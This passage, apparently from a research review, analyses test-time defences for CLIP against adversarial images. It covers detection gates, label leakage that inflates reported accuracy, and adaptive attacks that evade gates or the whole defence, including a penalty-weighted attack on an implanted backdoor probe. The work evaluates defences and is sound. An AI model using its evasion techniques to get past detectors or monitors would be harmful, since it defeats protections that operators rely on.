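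d(x) = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖

where φ is the image encoder and n is uniform noise of up to 24/255 per pixel value. If d is above 0.85, the image goes to a correction method such as TTC or AOM. Otherwise, CLIP classifies it as usual.

They suggest that the reversal happens because an attack leaves the image's embedding in a small, fragile region. Weak noise doesn't move it out of that region, but strong noise does, and the embedding then jumps back towards where a clean image with the same noise would land. Their measurements fit this account, since the embeddings of attacked images became more similar to clean ones as the noise increased. Blurring, shifting and recolouring the image also separated attacked images from clean ones once the changes were strong enough.

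To choose the threshold, Malik and colleagues tried a range of values and kept the one with the highest average of clean and robust accuracy on their eight test datasets. They used strong random noise as the correction in this search, then applied the same threshold to other corrections. With AOM at its strongest setting, the gate raised clean accuracy from 53.9% to 72.9% and lowered robust accuracy only from 73.7% to 72.4%.

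### Test-Time Padding

*TTP* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025; CVPR 2026) uses a border instead of noise to detect attacked images. Its gate adds a plain border 32 pixels wide and computes the cosine similarity between the image's embeddings with and without it. The border barely changes a clean image's embedding but changes an attacked image's embedding a lot, probably because it disturbs the attacker's pattern, as cropping does. The gate treats an image as attacked if the similarity is 0.8 or lower.

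Li and colleagues say they chose the threshold empirically. In their supplement, detection accuracy peaks at 0.8 on all eight test datasets, with ViT-B/32 and attacks at 4/255. In that setting, the gate classified 98.5% of images correctly with a black border, 98.7% with a white one and 95.8% with a random one. These figures reflect both false alarms and misses. The false alarms evidently did little harm, since clean accuracy fell only from 57.4% to 57.1%.

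For a flagged image, the method makes 64 altered views, keeps those with the lowest entropy and adjusts the border's pixel values in one gradient step to lower the average entropy of those views. It then combines the predictions, giving more weight to views whose embeddings are close to the attacked image's embedding with the border and far from its embedding without the border. Robust accuracy was 39.7%, compared with 35.3% for R-TPT. Most of this accuracy did not depend on adjusting the border, since a fixed border without the special weights already gave 37.5%.

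A reliable detector also lets a defender process clean images differently. When Li and colleagues passed unflagged images to TPT, accuracy on clean images rose to 57.9%, slightly above that of undefended CLIP.

### ReACT-CLIP

ReACT-CLIP, released in August 2026, combines two measurements. One is r, the relative increase in the embedding's movement between weak and strong noise, which the method also uses to set the strength of the correction. The other, J, measures how much the class probabilities change when the image is slightly shifted, blurred and recoloured:

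J = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(p′ ‖ m)

p and p′ are the predictions for the original image and its altered copy, and m is their average. J is zero when the two predictions agree. If CLIP gives "dog" 88% for the attacked cat photograph but "cat" 88% for the altered copy, J is 0.33. The gate flags an image when r + J is at least 0.7.

ReACT-CLIP uses the second measurement, J, to catch weak attacks. Suppose a clean image and a weakly attacked one both have r = 0.45. Defend-CLIP, an earlier method, flags every image with r above 0.35, so it would correct both. If J is 0.01 for the clean image and 0.33 for the attacked one, the totals r + J are 0.46 and 0.78, and ReACT-CLIP corrects only the attacked image.

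Malik and colleagues compared the two gates on 12 datasets, using images that undefended CLIP classifies correctly. A false alarm can introduce an error only on these images.

| Error | r alone, threshold 0.35 | r + J, threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on clean images | 25.8% | 4.6% |
| Misses at 1/255 | 14.9% | 6.8% |
| Misses at 4/255 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Misses at 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

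With the combined gate, ReACT-CLIP had 65.4% clean accuracy, about one point below undefended CLIP, and 58.5% robust accuracy at 1/255. Robust accuracy was higher at 4/255 (61.0%), because the gate misses more of the weaker attacks. An attacker with a budget of 4/255 would therefore reduce accuracy more by attacking at 1/255.

Detecting an attack doesn't guarantee that the defence can correct it. At 16/255, the gate based on r alone caught every attacked image, but a correction of fixed strength restored accuracy to only 10.6%. Scaling the correction to r, with the same gate, raised accuracy to 60.5%. At 1/255, scaling added only 6.4 points.

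Malik and colleagues attacked only images that CLIP had classified correctly and left the others unaltered. They warn that attacking images CLIP already gets wrong inflates the results of embedding corrections, because these can overshoot towards the correct class. This probably inflated the earlier results for drift gating with AOM somewhat.

### Backdoor as Probe

A backdoor is a hidden rule that someone builds into a model to make it produce an output of the attacker's choice when a certain trigger appears in the input. *Backdoor as Probe*, released in September 2026, uses this idea for defence. The defender edits CLIP so that the typical effect of an attack triggers a signal that the defender can read.

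The edit changes one weight matrix, W, in layer 6 of the image encoder. This matrix multiplies a vector of activations, h, that the encoder has computed from the image. Wang and colleagues build the edit in four steps:

1. They run 1,000 ImageNet images and their attacked versions through the encoder and average the differences in h. This gives the typical shift that an attack causes.
2. They find the 256 directions in which the activations of clean images are smallest. The trigger t is the part of the typical shift that lies in these directions, with the most weight on those where clean activations are weakest. They scale it to length 5.
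3. They choose an arbitrary phrase, "a white teapot", and convert its text embedding into a direction in the layer's output. They keep only the part that lies in the 32 output directions that clean images use least. This is the target y, scaled to length 40.
4. They add a matrix that turns t into y:

W′ = W + y tᵀ / ‖t‖²

Since tᵀt equals ‖t‖², multiplying t by the new matrix gives Wt + y. Of all the edits with this property, this one has the smallest sum of squared weight changes.

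To test an image, the defender measures how strongly the layer's output points along y. Write ŷ and t̂ for y and t scaled to length 1. The probe's reading is then

p(x) = ŷ · W′h = ŷ · Wh + 8 (t̂ · h)

where 8 is the ratio of the two lengths, 40/5. The first term is small for clean images because they barely use the direction ŷ. If a clean image's activations extend 0.05 along t̂, the second term is 0.4. If an attack raises this to 0.3, the term becomes 2.4. The gate flags an image when p is at least 1.93.

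The formula suggests that the edit may not be needed. Apart from the small first term, the reading is eight times t̂ · h, which a defender could compute from the unedited model. Wang and colleagues show that clean and attacked readings overlap before the edit and separate after it, but they take the readings along ŷ in both cases. Reading the unedited activations along t̂ would be a more informative comparison. The teapot plays no special role, since replacing it with a sports car, a chair or a cat changed average accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

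The method corrects only flagged images, in three steps of 2/255 each, with a total limit of 4/255. The first two steps push the embedding away from its starting point, as in TTC. The last step pulls the activations back towards the directions that clean images mainly use. Without the pushing steps, robust accuracy fell from 52.3% to 22.3%. Wang and colleagues did not report a version with only the pushing steps, so the value of the last step is unclear.

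With ViT-B/16 and PGD-10 at 1/255, *Backdoor as Probe* raised average robust accuracy over 16 datasets from 1.0% to 52.3% and lowered clean accuracy from 63.6% to 61.1%. R-TPT reached 51.2% robust and 63.3% clean accuracy in the same test, so the two methods are about equally accurate, but R-TPT takes much longer per image.

Wang and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the probe. This attack maximises

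L = cross-entropy of the edited model − β × max(0, p(x) − 1.93)

The attack searches for an image that the edited model misclassifies, with a penalty, weighted by β, whenever the probe's reading is above the threshold. The table shows robust accuracy on ImageNet for ten-step attacks at 1/255.

| β | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | 39.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 34.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 27.2 |
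| 1 | 2.6 | 34.7 |

Robust accuracy falls from 39.6% to 27.2% when the attacker knows about the probe. With a larger penalty, the attack causes fewer errors because it uses too much of its budget to evade the probe.

The attack targeted the edited classifier and the probe, but not the correction. It did not compute the effect of the three correction steps on the image, so it could not optimise perturbations to survive them. It also did not combine the four values of β. An attacker could try all of them on each image and keep whichever works, which can only lower accuracy further. Accuracy against an attacker who knows the whole defence is therefore at most 27.2%.

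### Do the thresholds carry over?

Each of the four gates uses one fixed threshold for all datasets, but the developers chose these thresholds in different ways.

| Gate | Quantity measured | Flags an image if | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-noise drift | Movement of the embedding under strong noise | above 0.85 | Best average accuracy on eight test datasets, attacks at 4/255 |
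| Test-Time Padding | Similarity of the embeddings with and without a border | 0.8 or lower | Empirical choice, checked on eight test datasets at 4/255 |
| ReACT-CLIP | Increase in movement from weak to strong noise, plus change in prediction | 0.7 or higher | Compromise chosen from results on 12 test datasets, attacks from 1/255 to 16/255 |
| *Backdoor as Probe* | Activation along an implanted direction | 1.93 or higher | 95th percentile of readings for clean ImageNet images |

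Only *Backdoor as Probe* has a threshold that does not depend on the test datasets, apart from ImageNet. The other three results are somewhat optimistic because the developers chose the threshold using the same data they report results on. The bias is probably small for ReACT-CLIP, because moving its threshold anywhere between 0.6 and 0.9 changed average clean accuracy by at most 1.6 points and robust accuracy at 1/255 by at most 4.3 points.

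A threshold that works well on average can work poorly on some datasets. ReACT-CLIP has the most detailed results for individual datasets. Its false-alarm rate ranged from 0.5% on STL10, a dataset of everyday objects, to 12.6% on OxfordPets. At 1/255, it missed 0.9% of attacks on food images and 16.3% of attacks on satellite images. The gate based on r alone was much less consistent, with false alarms on 2.6% of CIFAR-100 images but 67.5% of OxfordPets images.

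Wang and colleagues set the detection threshold in *Backdoor as Probe* at 1.93, which should raise false alarms on about 5% of clean ImageNet images. The rate seems to vary on other datasets. Clean accuracy at classifying car models fell by 6.4 points with ViT-B/16 and 12.6 points with ViT-B/32. Correcting 5% of the images can't lower accuracy by more than five points, so either the gate flagged more of the cars or the edit changed some answers. Wang and colleagues also report that the probe separates clean from attacked images well on every dataset. But they show this with ROC curves, which cover all thresholds and so don't show how well 1.93 works on each dataset.

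A detection threshold transfers more easily from weak attacks to strong ones than from strong to weak. ReACT-CLIP's gate catches nearly everything from 4/255 upwards, and almost all of its misses occur at 1/255. Li and colleagues report near-perfect detection for padding at 4/255, which is little evidence of how it performs on weaker attacks. Evidence for drift gating on weak attacks is also limited. Its developers saw the reversal under strong noise for attacks at 1/255 too, but only in averages, which do not show how many weakly attacked images exceed 0.85.

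*Backdoor as Probe* tested the easier direction, building its trigger with attacks at 1/255 and testing against attacks at 4/255. Averaged over the 16 datasets, its robust accuracy under PGD at 4/255 was about 42%, compared with 35% for R-TPT. Under the targeted attack from AutoAttack, its accuracy fell to 22%, below R-TPT's 30%. It is unclear from these figures whether the probe missed the attacks or the correction failed to undo them.

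How well the gates work depends even more on the type of model. Malik and colleagues found that strong noise moved the embeddings of clean and attacked images by almost the same amount in FARE and ΔCLIP, so no drift threshold could separate the two kinds of image. A defender who adds a correction to either model has to apply it to every image or find another way to recognise attacks.

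## Robustness when the attacker knows the defence

The gates in the previous section detect attacks by the traces they usually leave, and an attacker who knows about a gate can try to avoid leaving them. Nearly all the robust accuracies reported so far for test-time defences were measured against attackers who did not know about the defence. When researchers design the attack around the whole defence, robust accuracy often falls to a few per cent. Even the results against unaware attackers can mislead, because some defences use the attack itself to recover the right answer.

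### What a bare-model attack measures

Let f be the model that the attacker computes the attack against, and D the complete system that classifies the image. A standard test then has two parts:

attack: maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all permitted δ

robust accuracy: the share of images for which D(x + δ) gives y

With a fine-tuned encoder such as FARE, f and D are the same model, but with TTC, f is plain CLIP and D is CLIP plus TTC's gate and counterattack. The result for TTC therefore measures how many of the errors the attacker found in CLIP remain after TTC's correction. If D makes mistakes that CLIP does not, this attack finds them only by chance.

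*CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* explicitly assumes that the attacker has the model's weights and gradients but doesn't know what the user does at test time. In the ReACT-CLIP paper, Malik and colleagues list six defences whose published results rest on the same assumption (TTC, AOM, Defend-CLIP, DOC, MAC and R-TPT), and they adopt it themselves. Their attacker doesn't know whether a defence exists. Using a stronger attack algorithm doesn't remove the assumption. ReACT-CLIP's tests include 100-step PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack, but all of them target undefended CLIP.

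### ATAC: more accurate under attack than without one

ATAC, which Su and Balogh released in November 2025, shows how far such a test can mislead. It corrects the embedding in four steps:

1. The encoder embeds the image and five altered copies: a mirror image and rotations by 15 and 30 degrees in each direction.
2. ATAC subtracts the original's embedding, z, from that of each copy and averages the differences. This gives the average shift, d.
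3. It measures how well the individual shifts agree with d, using their average cosine similarity. If this is above 0.85, ATAC treats the image as attacked.
4. It replaces the embedding of a flagged image with z + 7d and leaves other embeddings unchanged.

Rotating or mirroring an attacked image partly undoes the attack, so the copies' embeddings all move in a similar direction. The copies of a clean image scatter. (The paper prints the subtraction in step 2 the other way round. That would push the embedding away from the copies and could hardly produce the reported results, so it is probably a sign error.)

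Su and Balogh tested ATAC on CLIP ViT-B/32 with PGD-10 at 4/255. Over 13 datasets, it averaged 80.9% robust accuracy but only 60.2% clean accuracy. The gap was widest on Country211, where the model has to name the country where a photo was taken. ATAC classified 16.5% of the clean photos and 65.6% of the attacked ones correctly on that dataset.

An attacker facing ATAC would do better to leave the images unchanged, so ATAC's true robust accuracy is at most 60.2% on average and 16.5% on Country211.

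### How an attack reveals the correct label

A little algebra shows where the extra accuracy comes from. If m is the average embedding of the copies, then d = m − z, and the corrected embedding is

z + 7(m − z) = 7m − 6z

The score for a class with text embedding t is therefore 7(m · t) − 6(z · t), which is higher when the class matches the altered copies well and the attacked image poorly. Ordinary PGD raises the loss for the correct class, so it usually lowers that class's score the most, and ATAC then favours that class.

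Suppose CLIP mistakes a photograph of a cat for a dog before any attack. PGD still lowers CLIP's score for the correct label, "cat". Suppose also that the altered copies undo half of this effect.

| | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.250 | 0.270 |
| Attacked image | 0.220 | 0.280 |
| Average of altered copies | 0.235 | 0.275 |
| After ATAC's correction | 0.325 | 0.245 |

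The attack has corrected a wrong answer. Without the attack, the copies would show no consistent shift away from "dog", and the model would still misclassify the image.

Su and Balogh give essentially the same explanation and test it by varying how much the attack reveals. The table shows ATAC's accuracy on six datasets. Its clean accuracy on them averages 58.1%.

| Attack | ATAC's accuracy |
|---|---|
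| Ordinary PGD, 4/255 | 81.4 |
| Ordinary PGD, 127.5/255 | 88.7 |
| PGD that stops as soon as CLIP is wrong | 54.1 |
| Attack that displaces the embedding without using a label | 37.5 |
| Targeted attack, towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4 |

ATAC became more accurate when the attacker was allowed to change each pixel value by up to half its range. This is a warning sign that the attack was ineffective, and CLIPure's original results showed the same sign. The targeted attack lowered ATAC's accuracy by 46 points. It aims at a wrong class and never uses the correct one, which removes much of the clue to the correct class.

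None of these attackers knew about ATAC. The early-stopping and targeted attacks also reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.2% or less, so choosing them makes an attacker almost no less effective against an undefended model. Su and Balogh point out that ATAC still matches or beats most rivals when the clues are weaker. The raw numbers support this, but R-TPT's 32.6% average on the same six datasets was measured under ordinary PGD. ATAC's lead over R-TPT shrinks from 49 points to three, and nobody in this comparison ran the targeted attack on R-TPT.

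### The same leak in other defences

Malik and colleagues call the effect label leakage and measured it in AOM and Defend-CLIP, which also move the embedding past an average of altered copies. Their 12 datasets contain more than 140,000 test images, and plain CLIP misclassifies about a third of them. When they attacked these images and then applied the correction, up to about two-thirds were classified correctly. When they applied the correction without attacking first, almost none were, so the clue to the right class comes from the attack.

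With the strongest corrections, measured robust accuracy reached 85.3% at 16/255, although plain CLIP classifies only 66.5% of the clean images correctly. At Defend-CLIP's published settings, measured robust accuracy was inflated much less, by 3.7 points for attacks at 1/255 and 4.5 points at 4/255.

AutoAttack normally skips images that the model already misclassifies, and ReACT-CLIP's tests do the same. This probably explains why ATAC scored 60.2% under AutoAttack at 4/255, just below plain CLIP's clean accuracy of 60.8% on the same datasets. Skipping these images prevents a defence from gaining accuracy on images that CLIP got wrong before any attack. But an attack on a correctly classified image also points away from the correct label, and a correction can still exploit that direction. ATAC's 35.4% under targeted attacks is far below its clean accuracy, so it must fail on many images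 that CLIP had classified correctly. A defence can therefore score below clean accuracy and still depend on the information that the attack leaks about the correct label.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer*, built a defence on nearly the same correction as ATAC. Their method, directional bias-guided defence (DBD), makes 31 altered copies by cropping, compressing, blurring and adding noise. It keeps the 16 embeddings with the most confident predictions, counting the original, and checks whether they shift in a common direction. If they do, DBD moves the embedding 2.5 times as far as the average shift. Otherwise it uses the average embedding.

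With CLIP ViT-B/16 and 100-step PGD at 4/255, DBD averaged 93.8% robust accuracy on ten datasets, compared with 67.8% clean accuracy. DBD relies on the same leak as ATAC, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. On five datasets, they found that DBD correctly classified between 84.6% and 95.8% of the attacked images that CLIP had misclassified before the attack.

Increasing the step size raised robust accuracy across all the experiments from 34.8%, when moving exactly to the average of the copies, to 92.1%, when moving 2.5 times as far. The attacked image's scores count against a class only when the step goes past the average, as in the formula for ATAC.

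Liu and colleagues also tried to remove the leak by using CLIP's predictions as labels for the attack. DBD then averaged 66.8% on six datasets, close to CLIP's clean accuracy of 67.5%, and they take this as evidence that DBD works without the true labels. But when CLIP classifies an image correctly, its prediction is the true label, so the attack reveals as much as before. For the other images, the attack reveals CLIP's wrong answer. A defence that only recovered the label used in the attack would therefore score about as well as CLIP does on clean images, as DBD did. A targeted attack that ignores the true label, like the one Su and Balogh used, would be a better test.

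DBD reverses the attacks it was tested on. Its correction pointed almost exactly from the attacked image's embedding towards the clean one, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. This makes DBD useful against ordinary PGD, but we can't infer from this how well it works when an attacker chooses the direction with DBD in mind.

### Attacks designed around the defence

Su and Balogh tested two such attackers, both of whom know ATAC's alterations, threshold and step size. One tries to avoid triggering the gate, so that the image reaches plain CLIP uncorrected. The other allows the correction and searches for images that the whole system still misclassifies. Su and Balogh also ran matching attacks on TTC. The table gives their averages over six datasets at 4/255, along with Liu and colleagues' results for DBD on Caltech101 at the same budget.

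| Defence | Attack on plain CLIP | Attack that evades the gate | Attack on the whole defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 16.5 | 2.8 | 1.3 |
| ATAC | 76.7 | 24.3 | 7.2 |
| DBD, Caltech101 only | 99.4 | not reported | 1.3 |

(The individual results in Su and Balogh's table average slightly differently from the printed averages, giving a fall from 79.7% to 7.7% for ATAC and from 16.5% to 1.1% for TTC.)

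Su and Balogh emphasise that ATAC kept more accuracy than TTC, but both lost more than 90% of their measured robustness. The comparison may be unfair to TTC, since the supplement lists a counterattack budget of 2/255 for this test, half the usual value. Both attacks took only ten steps, and an attacker could run both on each image and keep whichever worked, so the true robust accuracies are probably even lower.

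Trying to evade ATAC's gate was less effective than attacking the whole defence. Su and Balogh explain that pushing an image far from its correct class tends to make the copies' shifts agree, which is what the gate detects. They suspect that the attack on the whole defence succeeds because it finds perturbations that rotation and mirroring don't weaken.

DBD held up better against a smaller perturbation budget. On a ResNet-50 version of CLIP at 1/255, an attack on the whole defence lowered its accuracy on Caltech101 from 98.7% to 50.8%. At 4/255 on ViT-B/16, the attack succeeded almost every time, although DBD still flagged about 81% of the images. Liu and colleagues conclude that the attacks remain detectable, but this attacker had no reason to avoid detection, because DBD responded to a flagged image by correcting it, and the attack had already turned that correction towards a wrong class.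 If DBD rejected flagged images instead, the attacker would also have to evade detection, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

TAPT, which adjusts prompts for both encoders, seems to be an exception. Wang and colleagues tested it against two adaptive attacks on 11 datasets. The first attacker knows that the prompts change with each image, and varies the image during the attack so that the perturbation depends less on any one prompt. TAPT's robust accuracy under this attack was 50.1%, which they describe as similar to the result under ordinary PGD. The second attacker also targets TAPT's comparison with ImageNet statistics, which lowered accuracy to 46.3%. The largest drop was on satellite images, from 39.6% to 29.5%.

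These figures are much better than those for ATAC or TTC, but the attack, as Wang and colleagues describe it, was incomplete. It targeted CLIP's similarity scores and the comparison with ImageNet, but not the entropy term that also drives the prompt update. The entropy term contributed more than the comparison in their ImageNet test, where robust accuracy was 21.2% without per-image tuning, 28.7% with the comparison alone, 38.3% with the entropy term alone and 48.2% with both. They also report that the attack converged much more slowly than ordinary PGD, so a longer attack might have lowered accuracy further. The supplement doesn't give the attack budget, which makes the figures hard to compare with the others.

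### One shared assumption

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) re-tested six recent test-time defences for CLIP. It found that the published results substantially overestimated the defences' robustness and that even basic adaptive attacks defeated them.

The paper traces the failures to the assumption that some measurement of the image differs between clean and attacked images. Each defence uses such a measurement to decide whether to keep or change CLIP's answer. The gates of TTC, ATAC, DBD and all four methods in the previous section work this way. The measurements vary, but developers chose each one by studying attacks whose makers had no reason to control it.

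A gate also gives an attacker two ways to succeed. If an attacked image looks clean, the system returns plain CLIP's answer, which has almost no protection. If the image looks attacked, the system changes the answer, and the attacker can try to make that change harmful. A gate that separates ordinary attacks from clean images almost perfectly may still fail against either approach. In the earlier test of *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang and colleagues attacked the probe but not the correction, so they covered only the first approach.

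In their drift-gating paper, Malik and colleagues justify testing with attackers unaware of the defence partly by arguing that the gate only detects attacks and leaves the underlying correction unchanged. The ICML paper's diagnosis suggests instead that the gate is the part that most needs an adaptive test, because it decides whether the correction runs at all.

The ICML paper also introduces CLIP-MAD (Manipulating Assumed Difference), an attack that targets this assumption. It markedly reduced the robustness of a range of defences across 13 datasets. It doesn't need full gradients through the defence, which would take a lot of computation, and an attacker can combine it with existing attacks.

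### An earlier warning

Test-time defences for ordinary image classifiers had already gone through the same cycle. In 2022, Croce and colleagues re-tested nine of them on CIFAR-10, giving the attacker full knowledge of each defence, and found that all nine were less robust than their papers had reported. The table shows results for six of them, all at a perturbation budget of 8/255 except closed-loop control, which they tested at 2/255.

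| Defence | Reported | Re-tested | Underlying model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-adversary | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 |
| Hedge Defense | 65.7 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Stable neural ODE | 57.8 | 52.2 | 53.9 |
| Purification with an energy-based model | 69.7 | 33.7 | 0.0 |
| Closed-loop control | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 |
| Purification with a self-supervised objective | 51.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

The first three defences were added to adversarially trained classifiers. Their re-tested accuracy is close to that of the classifier alone, so the test-time step either didn't help or slightly reduced accuracy. Four of the nine defences made the underlying model less robust, by 1.0 to 5.5 points. The last three in the table were applied to models with no robustness, and two of them provided almost none.

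Like those last three, most test-time defences for CLIP start with a model that has almost no robustness of its own, in this case plain CLIP. The TTC experiments also included Anti-adversary and Hedge Defense, so researchers developing defences for CLIP had reason to expect the problem. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* acknowledges it, and its supplement outlines an attack on TTC. Su and Balogh used that approach in their test.

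The re-tests don't show that every test-time defence must fail, because the energy-based method raised one model's accuracy under attack from zero to 33.7%. However, it took 176 times as long as the model alone. Croce and colleagues still considered test-time defences a promising area of research, provided that developers tested them properly.

### When attackers may not know the defence

Liu and colleagues reasonably argue that a company usually keeps its test-time defence private, so an attacker might have only the public model to work with. An attacker who wrongly assumed that a system used DBD would also mostly fail, because undefended CLIP kept 81.1% accuracy on Caltech101 against images designed to defeat DBD at 4/255. An attacker who was unsure could look for perturbations that work both with and without DBD, but Liu and colleagues didn't test this.

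Wang and colleagues make a similar argument for TAPT. They say it creates a "strategic dilemma" because an attacker who ignores the defence achieves less, but taking it into account also makes the attack less effective. Their results support only the first claim. Taking more of the defence into account made the attack slower but more successful, leaving TAPT with 46.3% accuracy instead of 50.1%.

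An attacker is most plausibly unaware of the defence when they prepare images in advance, aim at any system that uses CLIP, and never see how a particular system responds. Someone who posts altered pictures online to mislead unknown image filters might be in this position. Attacking the bare model is then the right kind of test, but the test should include targeted attacks and others that reveal less about the correct label. These attacks require no knowledge of the defence, and ATAC's results show how much they can matter.

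Keeping a defence secret helps much less if the attacker can submit images and see the answers. Croce and colleagues attacked Anti-adversary using only its predicted labels, without details of how it worked, and removed its entire reported gain of 12.6 points. Secrecy is also hard to maintain when a company uses a published method with its standard settings. The code for DBD and ReACT-CLIP is public, and an attacker could try the few best-known methods in turn.

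Defenders also point out, correctly, that adaptive attacks take more computation. Su and Balogh needed 0.65 seconds per image to attack ATAC and 0.15 seconds to attack TTC. The extra time might discourage someone who wants to alter millions of images. But attacking 1,000 images protected by ATAC would take only about 11 minutes, and many attackers need only one image to succeed.

A fair comparison has to allow for a company keeping its fine-tuned encoder private too. When the R-TPT experiments tested every defence on the same perturbations, computed against plain CLIP, FARE was more robust than R-TPT. Fine-tuned encoders therefore look considerably more robust than their usual results suggest if attackers know only the public model.

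## Robustness to attacks, datasets and tasks a defence was not tuned for

The attackers in this section do not know about any correction made at inference, but they may use a larger perturbation budget or a different loss function than the defence's developers expected. The images may also come from an unfamiliar field, or the image encoder may serve a chat model instead of a classifier. A fine-tuned encoder's robustness depends on the images and attacks used in training. A test-time defence depends on thresholds, noise levels and step counts, which its developers usually chose by testing a few kinds of attack.

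### Larger perturbation budgets

Fine-tuned encoders lose most of their robustness when an attack's perturbation budget exceeds the one used in training. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* tested encoders tuned on TinyImageNet at 1/255. When the attack budget rose from 1/255 to 4/255, average robust accuracy on 16 datasets fell from 26.5% to 6.5% for TeCoA, from 28.8% to 7.0% for PMG-AFT and from 20.0% to 1.5% for FARE. Encoders tuned at 4/255 reached only 10.0%, 10.7% and 3.7% against the 4/255 attack.

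Even TeCoA's small average gain from the larger training budget is partly an artefact, because about two-fifths of it comes from PCAM, a set of tissue images with two classes. *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (Brahma and Biswas) reports that TeCoA's robust accuracy on PCAM rose from 20.5% to 44.1%, which is still below the 50% that guessing would give.

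Encoders tuned on the full ImageNet dataset lose robust accuracy more slowly as attacks get stronger. Schlarmann and colleagues tuned a ViT-L/14 with FARE at 4/255, and its robust accuracy on unseen datasets fell from 45.9% to 32.4% when the attack budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255.

Xing and colleagues raised the number of TTC's counterattack steps from two to five for attacks at 4/255, so its 20.6% accuracy there doesn't show how it handles an attack strength it wasn't tuned for. Brahma and Biswas call this change unrealistic, since a defender doesn't know the attack's strength in advance. With its settings unchanged, their own method, Defend-CLIP, averaged 48.7% on 15 datasets at 4/255, compared with 21.5% for TTC. Part of this lead may come from label leakage. Defend-CLIP classified 37.9% of attacked satellite images correctly but only 31.1% of clean ones.

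Malik and colleagues compared all three groups at four budgets, using ten-step PGD and CLIP ViT-B/32. The table shows averages over 12 datasets. SS-TPT is a recent defence that tunes the prompt for each test image.

| Method | Group | Clean | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | training-time | 43.2 | 26.4 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| FARE | training-time | 54.4 | 22.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
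| SS-TPT | test-time adaptation | 63.3 | 55.2 | 36.7 | 24.2 | 13.1 |
| TTC | training-free | 62.6 | 32.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 5.5 |
| AOM | training-free | 50.6 | 55.9 | 49.6 | 30.8 | 13.3 |
| MAC | training-free | 66.1 | 23.7 | 33.3 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| Defend-CLIP | training-free | 62.7 | 47.4 | 46.9 | 28.1 | 10.6 |
| ReACT-CLIP | training-free | 65.4 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 59.9 | 59.8 |

The fine-tuned encoders do worst, but their test was the hardest, because the attacks evidently targeted their own weights. They are probably also the weak TinyImageNet encoders, since their clean accuracies are within 0.03 points of the averages from Xing and colleagues' figures for the same 12 datasets.

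Among the test-time defences, only ReACT-CLIP keeps more than about 13% accuracy at 16/255. It adjusts the strength of its correction to each image, but Malik and colleagues fitted the formula for this to PGD attacks at these same four budgets. Their experiment at 24/255 and 32/255 is a better test of unfamiliar budgets, and they report that accuracy remained stable there.

MAC is more accurate against attacks with a perturbation budget of 4/255 than against those with a budget of 1/255. It counterattacks more strongly when an image seems more corrupted, so it probably corrects weak attacks too little. An attacker allowed 4/255 could use the weaker attack instead and reduce MAC's accuracy to 23.7%.

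### Other search methods and aims

The method an attacker uses to search for a perturbation can affect robust accuracy as much as the perturbation's size. Each cell in the next table gives robust accuracy under PGD and then under the targeted automatic PGD from AutoAttack, both at 4/255 on CLIP ViT-B/16.

| Method | General objects | Fine-grained | Scenes | Specialised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-TPT | 36.2 → 28.4 | 46.4 → 42.8 | 26.7 → 26.4 | 27.5 → 23.2 |
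| TTC | 14.7 → 0.6 | 2.0 → 0.0 | 1.2 → 0.0 | 9.3 → 0.3 |
| *Backdoor as Probe* | 57.2 → 35.3 | 43.1 → 17.4 | 22.4 → 8.2 | 29.1 → 13.8 |
| CSR | 78.0 → 66.4 | 75.4 → 60.3 | 43.8 → 34.2 | 43.2 → 32.6 |

The figures come from Wang et al. and Nie et al. Both teams work at the same institute and report identical results for R-TPT and TTC, so their comparisons are not independent.

R-TPT changes least, losing less than eight points on general objects and less than five elsewhere. It outperforms *Backdoor as Probe* only on fine-grained images and scenes under ordinary PGD, but also on specialised images under automatic PGD. Wang and colleagues built their probe from ordinary PGD attacks on ImageNet, which may explain why it works less well against a different attack.

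TTC's collapse is less certain. Malik and colleagues measured 23.6% for TTC under AutoAttack at the same budget, on nine datasets and a different CLIP model, and Jiang and colleagues had found 22.0%. The model and the version of AutoAttack may explain part of the gap, but it is too large to rely on any one paper's ranking.

A longer attack on plain CLIP does not always do more damage to a defended system. On the same nine datasets at 4/255, Malik and colleagues compared 100-step PGD with a ten-step Carlini-Wagner attack. The shorter attack left lower accuracy in every case: 22.8% versus 31.3% for TTC, 32.5% versus 48.6% for MAC and 59.7% versus 63.7% for ReACT-CLIP. Extra steps fit the attack more closely to plain CLIP, which may make the attack easier to disrupt.

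Fine-tuned encoders also differ in how well they withstand a change of attack. In Lu and colleagues' tests at 1/255, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered TeCoA's accuracy by about one point and PMG-AFT's by 14.

An attacker can also pursue a different aim. Wang and colleagues and Nie and colleagues tested three on ImageNet, using 50 PGD steps at 4/255:

- A cross-modal attack lowers the image's similarity to the correct class text.
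- A targeted attack raises the probability of a chosen wrong class.
- A label-free attack moves the image's embedding away from its original position, without using any text.

| Method | Clean | Cross-modal | Targeted | Label-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 40.9 | 2.7 | 25.4 | 10.2 |
| ET3 | 58.6 | 3.3 | 24.5 | 15.9 |
| *Backdoor as Probe* | 60.3 | 34.6 | 36.1 | 42.4 |
| CSR | 62.5 | 60.3 | 46.9 | 49.7 |

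CSR does best against the cross-modal attack, which uses the correct label most directly. Its accuracy falls by more than ten points when the attack targets a wrong class or uses no label, so label leakage probably contributed to its earlier results. TTC shows the opposite pattern, possibly because moving an embedding away from its attacked position helps more when the attack has pulled it towards one wrong class than when the attack has only pushed it away from the right one.

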